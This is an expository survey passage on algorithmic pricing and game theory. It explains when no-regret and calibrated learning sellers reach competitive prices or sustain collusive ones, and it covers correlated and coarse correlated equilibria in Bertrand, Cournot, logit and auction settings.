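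Foster and Vohra's proof suggests why sellers can reach correlated equilibrium much sooner than they can become fully calibrated. Step 3 only requires the forecasts to be right on average over all the rounds in which the player chose a given action, so individual forecasts don't have to match the observed frequencies. A seller with ten prices has ten such averages to get right, even if the grid contains trillions of forecasts. Fishelson and Mohri explain that full calibration is worth the effort when one set of forecasts has to serve decision-makers whose options and payoffs the forecaster doesn't know. A pricing program's own options are known, so low swap regret is the more realistic standard for it.

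## Which correlated equilibria exist in pricing games

Calibrated sellers can end up at almost any correlated equilibrium of their market, so they can keep prices high only if the market has a correlated equilibrium with high prices. The standard models of price competition have none, because their only correlated equilibrium is the competitive outcome, to within one step on the price grid. Sellers can do better in markets with several Nash equilibria, such as the hold-or-discount game.

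### The undercutting argument

Suppose sellers in Bertrand competition set prices in whole cents and have a unit cost of $1.00. The highest price an umpire recommends is $1.50, and one seller has just received that recommendation.

If the seller and its rival are both told $1.50, they split the trade and the seller earns 25 cents per customer in the market. At $1.49 it would take every customer and earn 49 cents from each. If the rival is always cheaper when the seller is told $1.50, the seller earns nothing at that price and would do better at $1.01. The rival never prices at cost in these rounds, because it could raise its price to $1.01 and still sell. The seller disobeys in both cases, so no correlated equilibrium includes $1.50.

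That makes $1.49 the highest price in use, and the same reasoning removes it, then $1.48, and so on down. With a margin of $m$ cents, a seller earns $m/2$ by sharing the market and $m-1$ by undercutting by a cent, so undercutting earns more whenever $m$ is above 2. The process stops at $1.02, where sharing and undercutting both earn one cent. If demand falls at all between $1.01 and $1.02, undercutting removes $1.02 as well. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any demand that does not rise with the price, both sellers post the same price in every correlated equilibrium, and that price is at most two steps above cost.

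Maiti and colleagues found that when there are three or more sellers, two sellers without swap regret are enough to keep the market price within two steps of cost, whatever the others do.

Sellers with a little swap regret can charge slightly more. Suppose customers will pay up to $2.00 and both sellers always charge $1.12. Each earns 6 cents per customer but could have earned 11 cents by undercutting the other, so its swap regret is 5 cents, or 5% of the largest possible payoff. If both charged $2.00, each would have a swap regret of 49 cents.

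The argument needs some changes if prices can vary continuously, since there is no "one step lower". Jann and Schottmüller (2014), in *Correlated equilibria in homogenous good Bertrand competition*, proved that for any decreasing demand, both sellers charge exactly cost in the only correlated equilibrium. Wu had dealt with linear demand in 2008. With cost set to zero, let $\bar p$ be the highest price that buyers ever pay. Suppose a seller charges $\frac34\bar p$ whenever the umpire recommends more. It loses at most $\frac14\bar p$ per unit on sales it would have made anyway, and it earns $\frac34\bar p$ per unit on sales its rival would have made at prices between $\frac34\bar p$ and $\bar p$. In a symmetric equilibrium, these two kinds of rounds are equally common, so the seller gains overall.

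This proof assumes that a monopolist's profit has a maximum. If a monopolist could earn any amount by charging enough, there would be no highest price to start from. Baye and Morgan showed in 1999 that in that case sellers can earn any finite profit in a mixed Nash equilibrium. Real buyers have limited budgets, so I expect this exception to matter little in practice.

When sellers have different costs, Jann and Schottmüller showed that the market price in any correlated equilibrium never exceeds the second-lowest cost, but it can be lower. Maiti and colleagues simulated two sellers using no-swap-regret algorithms over ten million rounds, with prices up to 1 and a cost of zero for one seller. When the other seller's cost was 0.5, the zero-cost seller most often charged about 0.5. When that cost was 1, the most common price was only about 0.8, and this price rose if the high-cost seller learned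 faster. The details of the algorithms therefore affect which correlated equilibrium the sellers reach, but in all of these equilibria the market price is at or below the high-cost seller's cost.

### Differentiated products

Undercutting is less profitable with logit demand, so ruling out high prices requires a different argument. Milgrom and Roberts published it in 1990, and it works because each seller's best price rises with its rival's price.

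In the baseline logit market, a seller would charge about 1.80 if its rival's price were so high that the rival sold nothing. No seller therefore has a reason to charge more, whatever it expects its rival to do. But if neither seller charges more than 1.80, neither has a reason to charge more than the best response to 1.80, which is about 1.61. Repeating the step gives 1.53, 1.50 and 1.48, and the sequence approaches the competitive price of 1.473. The lowest sensible price rises towards 1.473 in the same way. If the rival charges its cost of 1, the best response is 1.32, and the best response to 1.32 is 1.41.

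No correlated equilibrium includes a price that this process removes, so only the competitive price is left. The process removes the monopoly price of 1.925 at the first step, because no forecast, calibrated or not, would make it the best price for the current round.

*Strong Robustness to Incomplete Information and the Uniqueness of a Correlated Equilibrium* (Einy, Haimanko and Lagziel, 2019) gives the conditions under which the process removes all prices above the highest Nash equilibrium prices or below the lowest. The products must be substitutes, and a seller's demand must not become more sensitive to its own price when rivals raise theirs. Linear, constant-elasticity and logit demand each give only one Nash equilibrium, so only that equilibrium survives. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that the logit result also holds on a price grid,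 to within two steps.

### Quantity competition and potentials

In Cournot competition, sellers choose quantities instead of prices, and the price adjusts until everything sells. Liu (1996), in *Correlated equilibrium of Cournot oligopoly competition*, proved that the Nash equilibrium is the only correlated equilibrium if demand is linear and each seller has a constant unit cost, which may differ between sellers. Yi (1997) extended this to unit costs that rise with output and to differentiated products.

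Neyman (1997), in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games*, found a more general reason. Some games have a potential, which is a single function of everyone's actions that tracks each player's incentives. Whenever one player alone changes its action, its payoff changes by exactly as much as the potential does. For example, suppose two sellers have no costs and the price is $12-q_1-q_2$. Seller 1's profit is $q_1(12-q_1-q_2)$, and the potential is

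$$P(q_1,q_2)=12(q_1+q_2)-q_1^2-q_2^2-q_1q_2 .$$

Seller 1's profit and the potential $P$ have the same derivative with respect to $q_1$, $12-2q_1-q_2$, so seller 1 gains from changing $q_1$ exactly when the change raises $P$. The same is true of seller 2. The potential is highest at 4 units each, which is the Nash equilibrium.

Neyman proved that if actions vary continuously within fixed limits and the potential is smooth and strictly concave, like a dome, the only correlated equilibrium is the potential's peak.

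1. Suppose the umpire sometimes recommends quantities away from the peak. Each seller considers moving a small fraction of the way from its recommended quantity to its quantity at the peak.
2. Because the potential is a dome, the effects of these small moves on it add up to a gain from any starting point other than the peak.
3. Averaged over all recommendations, at least one seller's own move must therefore raise the potential, and with it that seller's profit.
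4. That seller can make the move knowing only its own recommendation, so it disobeys.

Suppose the umpire tells each seller to produce 3 units, half of the monopoly output. Each earns 18. A seller that moves a tenth of the way towards 4 produces 3.1 units and earns $3.1\times5.9=18.29$.

Exact potentials are rare in pricing. According to Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, Cournot competition has one only if demand is linear, and price competition between differentiated products only if demand is linear and symmetric. Ui (2007), in *Correlated equilibrium and concave games*, showed that sellers don't need a common potential, as long as their marginal profits satisfy

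$$\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial u_i(x)}{\partial x_i}-\frac{\partial u_i(y)}{\partial x_i}\right)(x_i-y_i)<0$$

for any two different combinations of actions $x$ and $y$, where $u_i$ is seller $i$'s profit. Roughly, the further the sellers move in some direction, the less they gain in total from going further. This is enough for the small moves in step 2 to add up to a gain, with each seller's move valued at its own marginal profit. For two Cournot sellers whose prices each fall by 1 per unit of their own output and by $g$ per unit of the other's, the condition holds whenever $g$ is between 0 and 2. For ordinary substitutes $g$ is at most 1.

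### Markets with several equilibria

Now suppose that every week two sellers each choose one of two markets to enter. A seller earns 3 if it has a market to itself and 1 if both enter the same market.

| | Rival enters A | Rival enters B |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter A** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| **Enter B** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

This game also has a potential, equal to 2 when the sellers are in different markets and 0 when they are in the same one. But the potential has two peaks, one for each way of dividing the markets, and the sellers have no actions in between. Neyman's theorem therefore does not apply, and an umpire can choose between the two peaks with any probabilities.

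In one such mixture, the sellers take turns. In odd weeks seller 1 enters A and seller 2 enters B, and in even weeks they swap. A seller that enters A knows its rival is in B, so it earns 3 by following the pattern and would earn 1 by breaking it. Each seller can forecast the other's move with certainty and always be right, so calibrated agents can follow this pattern forever.

They may also do worse. A seller told to enter A obeys as long as its rival is in B at least half the time, so a correlated equilibrium can have clashes in anywhere from none to half the weeks. Average earnings fall from 3 with no clashes to 2 with clashes in half the weeks. The sellers also earn an average of 2 if they choose markets by tossing separate coins.

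Taking turns earns the sellers no more here than a permanent division, with one seller always in A and the other always in B. Its advantage is fairness, because if a lone seller earned 4 in A and 2 in B, a permanent division would favour one seller, while taking turns would give each an average of 3. In the hold-or-discount game, as the previous section showed, correlation also raises the sellers' total above that of any Nash equilibrium.

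In both games, each seller wants to do the opposite of what its rival does. That incentive alone does not guarantee several equilibria. Cournot sellers also cut their output when a rival expands, but in the example above they cut only half a unit for each extra unit the rival produces, so each reaction is smaller than the last and the sellers settle at 4 units each. In the market-division game, a seller switches markets completely when its rival does. In ordinary price competition, by contrast, a seller's best reply to a lower price is usually to lower its own.

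### Collusion without sacrifice

Whether taking turns counts as collusion depends on the definition. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, quote Harrington's narrow definition, which requires rewards and punishments. They also quote Abada and co-authors, who hold that the prices themselves harm consumers, whatever strategies produced them.

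Under Harrington's definition, sellers who take turns are not colluding, because a seller that entered its rival's market would lose 2 in that same week and no threat of retaliation is needed to keep it out. Both sellers would also pass Hartline's regret test. Comparing their prices with stage-game Nash equilibrium prices wouldn't identify them as colluding either, because a permanent division of the markets is itself a Nash equilibrium.

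If prices are what matter, the answer depends on what the sellers would otherwise do. Buyers who face a lone seller every week would prefer two competing sellers. But if the sellers chose markets independently, they would choose the same one in half of the weeks, leaving the other market with no seller, so buyers as a whole could be better or worse off than with one seller in each market.

The hold-or-discount game is a clearer case of harm, since the shops gain by never discounting in the same week. But neither shop has a reason to ignore its recommendation, so telling each shop to maximise its current profit would change nothing. To lower prices, a regulator would have to disrupt the coordination or change the payoffs, for instance by making it cheaper for a third shop to open.

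### From the models to real markets

**Capacity limits.** The theorems on Bertrand competition assume that one seller can serve every buyer. Suppose instead that two sellers with no costs can each serve 60 customers, and that there are 100 customers who will each pay up to $10 for one unit. A seller that charges $10 always sells to at least 40 customers and earns at least $400. At any price below about $6.67, it would earn less than $400 even if it sold all 60 units. No correlated equilibrium includes such a price, so prices are far above cost in all of them. The same is true of every Nash equilibrium, so high prices here are not evidence of collusion.

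The undercutting argument also fails at its first step when sellers have limited capacity, because the seller with the highest price still gets the customers its cheaper rival can't serve. Kreps and Scheinkman's *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes* showed that if sellers first choose how much to produce and then compete on price, the only Nash equilibrium outcome is the Cournot one. The result leaves open how much more sellers with limited capacity could earn by correlating their prices.

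**Several products.** Neyman's and Ui's theorems let each seller choose several quantities or prices, so they cover sellers with many products if the game has a strictly concave potential or the marginal profits meet Ui's condition. The results above for Bertrand and logit competition cover only sellers that each set a single price. Selling several products can create a market-division game. For example, two supermarkets that each choose one of two products to promote every week may both prefer to promote different ones, even if competition over each product separately has only one equilibrium.

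**Shared signals.** Suppose both sellers subscribe to a data feed that contains no information about costs or demand. The feed can only play the umpire's role. If following its signals is in each seller's interest, the resulting distribution of prices is a correlated equilibrium of the original game. When sellers care only about the current round, such a feed can raise prices in the hold-or-discount game but not in the baseline logit market.

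A feed that reveals demand to both sellers changes the prices they should charge. If they know demand exactly and the market has only one correlated equilibrium at each level of demand, they will charge the competitive price for the current level. Their prices will then move together without being supracompetitive.

**Private information.** Sellers rarely know each other's costs exactly. Einy and colleagues studied games in which each player is very likely, but not certain, to have the payoffs in the model. They proved that, if payoffs are sufficiently continuous, every equilibrium of such a game is close to the model's Nash equilibrium exactly when that Nash equilibrium is the only correlated equilibrium. Small doubts about payoffs therefore cannot sustain high prices in the standard models with differentiated products. If a game has other correlated equilibria, private signals can lead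 players to them even when payoffs are certain.

When sellers differ more in what they know, signals can inform them as well as coordinate their actions. *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games* (2009) describes how players can learn about each other's private characteristics from an umpire's messages. A seller who learns this way that its rival's costs are high may safely raise its own price. The uniqueness theorems assume that costs and demand are known, so they do not rule out higher prices in this case.

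## How learners with a weaker guarantee can sustain high prices

Many standard learning algorithms guarantee low external regret but not low swap regret. After enough rounds, a seller using one of them could not have earned much more by charging the same price throughout, but it might have earned much more by replacing a particular price with another every time it charged that price. The play of sellers with this weaker guarantee approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In Bertrand competition, some of these equilibria have prices close to the monopoly level, whereas every correlated equilibrium has prices at or near cost.

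### Two sellers who always match

Suppose two Bertrand sellers have no costs and buyers will pay up to 1. In each round an umpire draws one random price $X$, and both sellers post it. The umpire draws high prices often enough that

$$\Pr(X>x)=\frac{1}{e\,x}\quad\text{for } \tfrac1e\le x<1,$$

where $e\approx2.718$. The price is therefore never below $1/e$, or about 0.37, and it is exactly 1 in about 37% of rounds. Its average is

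$$\frac1e+\int_{1/e}^{1}\frac{dx}{e\,x}=\frac2e\approx 0.74 .$$

The sellers split the trade, so each earns $1/e$, or about 0.37 a round. Now suppose one of them had charged the same price in every round while its rival's prices stayed as they were:

| Fixed price | Rounds in which the rival is dearer | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 92% | 0.37 |
| 0.60 | 61% | 0.37 |
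| 0.80 | 46% | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 1.00 | none, but 37% are ties | 0.18 |

A seller who fixes a higher price earns more per sale but wins fewer rounds, and the umpire's distribution makes these two effects cancel. No fixed price earns more than 0.37, so each seller's external regret is zero.

However, a seller that cut every price slightly, charging 0.79 instead of 0.80 and 0.49 instead of 0.50, would win every round and earn almost 0.74. Its swap regret is therefore about 0.37, as much as it currently earns. A fixed price can't exploit the rival this way because it doesn't vary with $X$.

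No coarse correlated equilibrium of this market earns the sellers more. If a seller earns $u$ per round on average, it must not be able to earn more by charging $x$ in every round, so its rival can price above $x$ in at most a fraction $u/x$ of rounds. The market price therefore averages at most $u+u\ln(1/u)$. For both sellers to earn $u$, the market price must average $2u$, which is possible only if $u$ is at most $1/e$.

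### Other demand curves and more sellers

*Beating the Best Nash without Regret*, by Ligett and Piliouras, describes work from 2010 that first showed two regret-minimising Bertrand sellers making significant profits. Maiti and colleagues extended this to every demand curve that does not rise with price. They proved that two sellers with equal costs always have a coarse correlated equilibrium in which each earns at least $1/(4e^2)$, about 3.4%, of the monopoly profit.

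That figure is a guaranteed minimum, and typical markets allow much more. Maiti and colleagues computed the best equilibrium for constant, linear, quadratic and exponential demand, and found that each seller earned roughly $1/e$ of the monopoly profit. The matching example suggests why the shape of demand matters little. With linear demand of $1-p$ and no costs, the monopoly price is 0.50 and the monopoly profit is 0.25. The umpire can choose the distribution of prices so that the total profit at the posted price, as a fraction of the monopoly profit, has the same distribution as $X$ had before. Prices then range from about 0.10 to 0.50, every fixed price in that range below 0.50 earns the same profit, and each seller gets 37% of 0.25.

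Adding sellers makes a large difference. With $n$ sellers and constant demand, the calculation that gave $2/e$ for two sellers gives $n e^{1-n}$ for their combined share of the monopoly profit:

| Sellers | Highest combined share of monopoly profit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 6 | 4% |

Each extra seller reduces what the others earn, but a seller that undercut the rest would still win the whole market. Maiti and colleagues proved that profits also decay exponentially with the number of sellers under other demand curves. Tacit collusion is less sensitive to the number of sellers. For example, five patient sellers, with a discount factor of at least 0.8, can share the entire monopoly profit. High prices that rest only on low external regret are therefore mainly a concern in markets with two or three sellers.

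For a broad class of demand curves, Maiti and colleagues found coarse correlated equilibria in which two sellers with unequal costs both earn a substantial fraction of what they could earn as monopolists. In any correlated equilibrium, by contrast, the high-cost seller earns nothing. The researchers also showed that even if one seller has no swap regret, both can still make large profits when the other has only the weaker guarantee of no external regret.

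### Bidders in auctions

The matching example also works as an auction. Suppose two bidders each value an item at 1, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. If both always bid $1-X$, the winner makes a profit of $X$, the same as the sellers' combined profit. The auctioneer receives only $1-2/e$ on average, or about 0.26.

Feldman, Lucier and Nisan proved in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (2016) that this is the worst case. When bidders know each other's values, revenue in every coarse correlated equilibrium is at least 26% of the second-highest value. In every correlated equilibrium, it is at least the full second-highest value, because a correlated equilibrium can only mix outcomes of Nash equilibria.

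A coarse correlated equilibrium can also give the item to the bidder who values it less. In one of Feldman and colleagues' examples, Alice values the item at 1 and Bob values it at 2, but Alice wins 4% of the time. The average price is about 0.91, whereas any correlated equilibrium would bring in at least 1. As with sellers, more competition helps, and when many bidders value the item equally, revenue approaches that value.

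### Quantity competition

For sellers who choose quantities, the results depend on the market. In the Cournot example from the previous section, the price is $12-q_1-q_2$ and there are no costs. If neither seller has external regret, each earns at least as much as it would from the best fixed quantity against its rival's average output. Adding these two conditions shows that total output must be 8 in essentially every round, as in the Nash equilibrium. The sellers can still vary their own quantities, with one producing 5 when the other produces 3, but buyers always pay the Nash price of 4. *Coarse correlated equilibria in duopoly games* (Sen Gupta, 2014) likewise found equilibria centred on the Nash equilibrium in a linear duopoly.

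*Improving Nash by coarse correlation* (Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta, 2014) studies a wider class of symmetric games with quadratic payoffs. These games have a concave potential, so correlated equilibria cannot improve on the Nash payoffs, but coarse correlated equilibria can. The best coarse correlated equilibrium needs only two combinations of actions.

Here is an example with these features. Suppose the price is $16-1.5(q_1+q_2)$ and a seller's unit cost falls as it produces more, from 4 to $4-0.5q$. Seller 1's profit is then

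$$q_1(12-q_1-1.5\,q_2).$$

In the Nash equilibrium, each seller produces about 3.43 units and earns about 11.8. If the sellers instead take turns, with one producing 6 units and the other nothing, the active seller earns 36, so each averages 18. No arrangement would earn them more in total. A seller that switched to producing the same amount every round would do best with 3.75 units and would earn only about 14.1. Taking turns is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, and it raises the price from about 5.7 to 7.

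This arrangement is not a correlated equilibrium. An idle seller knows that its rival is producing 6 units, so it could produce 1.5 units and earn 2.25 instead of nothing. A seller with no swap regret would make that change. The weaker guarantee only compares a seller's profit with what it would have earned by producing the same quantity in every round, and no single quantity lets it keep its profitable rounds as the sole producer while producing a little in the others.

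### Logit demand

With logit demand, the higher-priced seller keeps some customers, so the argument for Bertrand competition does not carry over directly. Nisan and Zerah found a simple construction for a market in which every customer must buy from one of the two sellers. With no costs and a differentiation parameter of 1, the competitive price is 2 and each seller earns 1.

Suppose both sellers charge 3 in seven rounds out of eight and 21 in the eighth. They split the market each time, so each earns

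$$\tfrac78\cdot\tfrac32+\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac{21}{2}=2.625 .$$

The best fixed price, about 18.2, earns only about 2.14 on average, although it takes most of the market when the rival charges 21. It makes almost no sales when the rival charges 3. A fixed price near 3 earns about 1.70. Neither seller has any external regret, because no fixed price would earn it more than it already earns. But a seller that charged 2.56 whenever it had charged 3, and 18.2 whenever it had charged 21, would earn about 3.5. Nisan and Zerah proved that two suitable prices can be found above any target.

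The construction depends on customers having to buy from one of the sellers, which also makes the monopoly price infinite. It does not work in the baseline logit market of Calvano and colleagues, where customers can buy nothing. If both sellers in that market always charged the monopoly price of 1.925, each would earn about 0.337, but a seller that always charged the competitive price of 1.473 against the same rival would earn about 0.368. If both charged 1.70, each would earn 0.304, while a seller that charged 1.473 instead would earn 0.310. Against a rival charging any other price, always charging 1.473 earns more than matching the rival, so no random mixture of matched prices can have zero external regret.

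Charging different prices doesn't seem to help the sellers collude. If one seller charges 1.70 and the other 1.50, they earn about 0.514 in total. The profit seller 1 would earn by switching alone to 1.473, plus the profit seller 2 would earn by doing the same, is about 0.545. Other pairs of prices give the same result, which suggests that the baseline market has no collusive coarse correlated equilibrium and that low external regret may be enough to ensure competition there.

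### Reaching a collusive equilibrium

Sellers may not reach a collusive equilibrium even when one exists. Maiti and colleagues stress that their theorem shows only that some learners with no external regret can sustain high prices. An ordinary algorithm with the same guarantee may never do so.

One can build learners that reach any coarse correlated equilibrium by giving both sellers' programs the same long list of prices, with the frequencies of that equilibrium. Each program follows the list as long as its rival does, and switches permanently to a standard algorithm with low external regret if the rival deviates. This keeps external regret low against any rival. But two sellers whose programs contain the same list have already coordinated, so the interesting question is whether sellers would reach such an equilibrium with algorithms they might install for other reasons.

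### Mean-based learners

Several of the best-known algorithms are mean-based, which means that they almost never play an action whose average past payoff is clearly below another's. More precisely, let $\sigma^t(a)$ be the total that action $a$ would have earned up to round $t$. An algorithm is mean-based if there is some $\gamma(t)$ that shrinks to zero such that

$$\sigma^t(a')-\sigma^t(a)>\gamma(t)\,t\quad\text{implies}\quad \Pr(a^t=a)\le\gamma(t).$$

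Multiplicative weights, the standard example, chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\eta\sigma^t(a)}$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.005 and one price would have earned 0.01 less per round than another. After 100,000 rounds its total is 1,000 lower, so the algorithm chooses it at most $e^{-5}$ times, or 0.7%, as often as the better price. After 200,000 rounds, this falls to 0.005%. Follow the perturbed leader, another mean-based algorithm, adds random noise to each action's past total and picks the action with the highest sum.

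Mean-based learners would not sustain the equilibrium in the matching example, which requires both to charge 1 in 37% of rounds. A fixed price of 1 would have earned only 0.18 a round, half as much as a fixed price of 0.99, so both learners would stop charging 1. The highest remaining price would then have the same problem, because it sells only when the rival charges it too, and a slightly lower price would win all of those sales.

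Bichler and colleagues proved a general version of this argument. In any game with finitely many actions, mean-based learners eventually stop playing every action that can be removed by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions. An action is dominated if another action, or a random mixture of actions, always does better. They used this result to prove that mean-based sellers reach competitive prices with all-or-nothing demand and with linear demand. For logit demand, they relied on simulations.

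The experiments also covered algorithms that are not mean-based. Collusion arose only when both sellers used Q-learning or both used an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. Q-learning estimates each price's long-run value. UCB scores each price by its average profit so far, plus a bonus if the price has rarely been tried, and chooses the price with the highest score. It makes no random choices, so two identical copies can end up trying the same prices in the same rounds. Each copy then sees only what a price earns when its rival charges the same price, which would make high prices look best. UCB's usual regret guarantee assumes that payoffs come from a fixed distribution, so it does not apply when the rival is also learning.

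### Domination-avoiding learners

Small changes to a learning algorithm can stop it from being mean-based. For example, a multiplicative-weights learner often lowers its learning rate in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$ when nobody knows how long the market will last. A payoff in round 100 then counts ten times as much as one in round 10,000, so a price that did well early on can stay in use even though its unweighted average payoff is worse than another price's. Algorithms with no swap regret are also never mean-based.

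Nisan and Zerah therefore defined a broader class of learners, which only have to avoid actions that have done worse almost every time. Action $a$ is $\delta$-dominated up to round $t$ if there is a single alternative $a'$ such that $a$ did at least as well as $a'$ in at most $\delta t$ of those rounds. A learner is domination-avoiding if, against any opponent and for any $\varepsilon>0$, there is some $\delta>0$ such that for all large enough $T$,

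$$\Pr_{t\sim U(1,\dots,T)}\big[a^t\text{ is }\delta\text{-dominated up to }t\big]\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $t$ is a round chosen evenly from the first $T$.

In the logit example with prices of 3 and 21, charging 18.2 would have earned more than charging 21 in every round, far more when the rival charged 21 and slightly more when the rival charged 3. A domination-avoiding learner must therefore stop charging 21. External regret does not reveal the mistake because it compares the profit from always charging 18.2 with the seller's total profit, including the profit from the many rounds in which the seller did well by charging 3.

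When all sellers are domination-avoiding, they eliminate prices in the same steps as in the previous section. In the baseline logit market, the share of rounds in which they charge more than 1.80 first shrinks toward zero. Rounds in which the rival charged more than 1.80 then become a negligible share of past rounds, so prices between 1.61 and 1.80 have done worse than 1.61 almost every time, and the sellers drop those too. The later stages work the same way.

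Nisan and Zerah proved that this works in any finite game for actions removed by repeatedly eliminating those that always do strictly worse than some single alternative. With logit demand and a price grid that has steps of at most $\varepsilon$ and extends to both sides of the competitive price $p^*$, only prices between $p^*-2\varepsilon$ and $p^*+2\varepsilon$ survive, so the share of rounds in which a seller charges any other price goes to zero.

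The two-step margin is conservative, and for fine price grids it shrinks to about one step. If prices in the baseline market are spaced 0.03 apart, Nisan and Zerah's formulas leave only prices between about 1.45 and 1.50.

### Which algorithms belong to the class

All mean-based learners are domination-avoiding, at least in games with finitely many actions. Unequal payoffs in such a game differ by at least some fixed amount, so an action that has done worse than another in nearly every round must also have a clearly lower average payoff. Multiplicative weights with a falling learning rate is also domination-avoiding. It gives early rounds the most weight, but if the action did worse in all but a small enough share of rounds, those exceptions could not outweigh the other rounds even if they all came at the start.

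Learners with no swap regret also belong to the class, and the proof shows where external regret falls short. Suppose that over a million rounds a seller charges some price 100,000 times, although one lower price would have done better in all but 1,000 of those rounds. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and unequal payoffs differ by at least 0.02. Switching to the lower price in all 100,000 rounds would gain at least 0.02 in each of 99,000 rounds and lose at most 1 in each of the other 1,000, for a net gain of at least $1{,}980-1{,}000=980$.

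If the seller kept this up, the gain would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so its swap regret would not vanish. The full proof also covers sellers that later stop charging the price, or whose price stops being dominated. Regret can change by at most 1 per round, so a large accumulated regret takes many rounds to shrink, and average regret stays too high to meet the no-swap-regret guarantee.

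This also explains, without using correlated equilibrium, why sellers with no swap regret compete in logit markets. It shows that a guarantee of low external regret is neither necessary nor sufficient for competition. Fictitious play is domination-avoiding even though it does not guarantee low external regret against every opponent. The scripted sellers have that guarantee and can still charge very high prices in a logit market without an outside option. Predicting prices from "low regret" therefore requires knowing which kind of regret is low and, if it is only external regret, which algorithm the sellers use and what market they are in.

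### What the theorem and simulation leave open

Nisan and Zerah simulated multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader in the baseline logit market, with 15 prices, a learning rate of 0.005 and a million rounds. Both algorithms reliably reached the competitive price, while Q-learning agents kept their prices above it. These results fit the theory but don't show which property of the algorithms was responsible. Low external regret may be enough to rule out high prices in this market, as the calculations above suggest. A test without an outside option, where collusive coarse correlated equilibria are known to exist, would separate this explanation from one that relies on another property of the algorithms.

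The simulation is more informative about speed than the theorem, which gives no time limit. At each stage of the elimination, the sellers may have to wait until earlier behaviour makes up only a small share of the record. If that share had to fall to 1%, each stage could take about 100 times as long as everything before it, and four stages after an initial 1,000 rounds would take about 100 billion rounds. The simulated sellers needed no more than a million rounds.

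The theorem also gives no protection in Bertrand competition. Whenever the rival is cheaper than both of two prices, both earn nothing, and such a tie counts as an exception to domination. In the matching example, every price the sellers use does at least as well as any given alternative in a substantial share of rounds. None of these prices is therefore $\delta$-dominated for small $\delta$, and sellers that avoid dominated prices could go on matching forever. Ruling this out requires the stronger property of being mean-based or of having no swap regret.

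A domination-avoiding learner can remember past prices. For example, a seller could run a separate domination-avoiding learner for each combination of prices in the previous round, and the combined program would still be domination-avoiding. But each of those learners must evaluate a price by its profit in the current round. Q-learning agents also count the estimated future profits from charging a price, so they can keep charging it even when a lower price would have earned more in almost every round.

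## What happens when only one seller is a calibrated learner

The convergence theorem requires every player to be calibrated. If one seller forecasts well and best-responds while its rival does something else, prices can stay far above cost, even in Bertrand competition. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) studies a market in which one seller, the learner, can use any algorithm with low external regret, and a second seller, the optimiser, then looks for the most profitable way to price against it. Both make large profits, although neither program's strategy includes threats.

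### How one seller can hold prices up

In the previous section's Bertrand market, with no costs and buyers who pay up to 1, an umpire drew a random price $X$ and both sellers posted it. Now the optimiser alone draws $X$ from the same distribution each round and posts it, whatever the learner does. The learner has to choose its price without seeing the draw.

Against this distribution, the learner earns $1/e$, or about 0.37 a round, at every price from $1/e$ to just under 1. The optimiser sells only when it is cheaper, so it needs the learner to choose the top of that range. It can bring this about by charging 1 in the 1% of rounds where its price would have been lowest. A learner with a fixed price of $x$ then wins an extra 1% of rounds and earns $0.01x$ more. It now makes 0.378 a round at a price of 0.99 and 0.374 at 0.60, so it learns to charge 0.99. The change costs the optimiser only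 about 0.004 a round.

A larger tilt works faster. The multiplicative-weights learner described earlier, with a learning rate of 0.005, takes about 250,000 rounds to become less than 1% as likely to choose 0.60 as 0.99. If the optimiser shifts 5% of rounds, this falls to about 50,000, at a cost of about 0.02 a round.

Once the learner charges just under 1, it sells in the 37% of rounds in which the optimiser charges 1. In the other rounds the optimiser is cheaper and sells at $X$, which earns it

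$$\int_{1/e}^{1} x\cdot\frac{1}{e\,x^2}\,dx=\frac1e .$$

Each seller therefore makes about 0.37, and buyers pay $2/e$, or about 0.74, on average.

The optimiser could earn much more in any one round by charging 0.98 against the learner's 0.99 and winning the whole market. But if it did this every round, the learner would move to 0.97, and the two would undercut each other down to cost. The optimiser gives up the sale in 37% of rounds to keep the learner's price high.

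The learner in this example can be perfectly calibrated and best-respond in every round. But the optimiser has an external regret of about 0.6 a round, because a fixed price of 0.98 would have won every sale if the learner had kept charging 0.99. Regret is calculated as if the rival's behaviour were fixed, whereas the optimiser does well because it expects the learner to react.

The optimiser also benefits from leaving the learner a large profit. If the learner's best price earns $v$, the optimiser can charge more than $x$ in at most a fraction $v/x$ of rounds, and its own profit is at most $v\ln(1/v)$. This bound is 0.32 when the learner earns 0.2 and 0.35 when it earns 0.5. Its maximum is $1/e$ (about 0.37), when both sellers earn the same.

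### What the theorems guarantee

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' proofs use a cruder strategy, in which the optimiser picks its price uniformly at random. The learner's best reply is to charge 0.50, which earns it 0.25 a round on average. The optimiser sells whenever it draws a lower price, and earns 0.125 a round on average. The proven minimum is only 6/625, or about 0.01, because the proof rounds down at several steps. A second theorem shows that if the optimiser earns $c$ a round against a learner with low external regret, the learner earns at least $c^2/8$. Prices therefore stay above cost whenever the second seller does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, and the gap does not shrink to zero as the price grid gets finer.

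These guarantees are much weaker than the paper's claim of "near-monopoly prices", which is based on numerical results for the best fixed distribution. For grids of up to 200 prices, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found that each seller earns about $(k-1)/(ek)$, where $k$ is the number of prices. With 100 prices, each seller earns 0.364 and the average price is 0.73. They did not prove this for every $k$, but the bound $v\ln(1/v)$ gives the same limit when prices can vary continuously.

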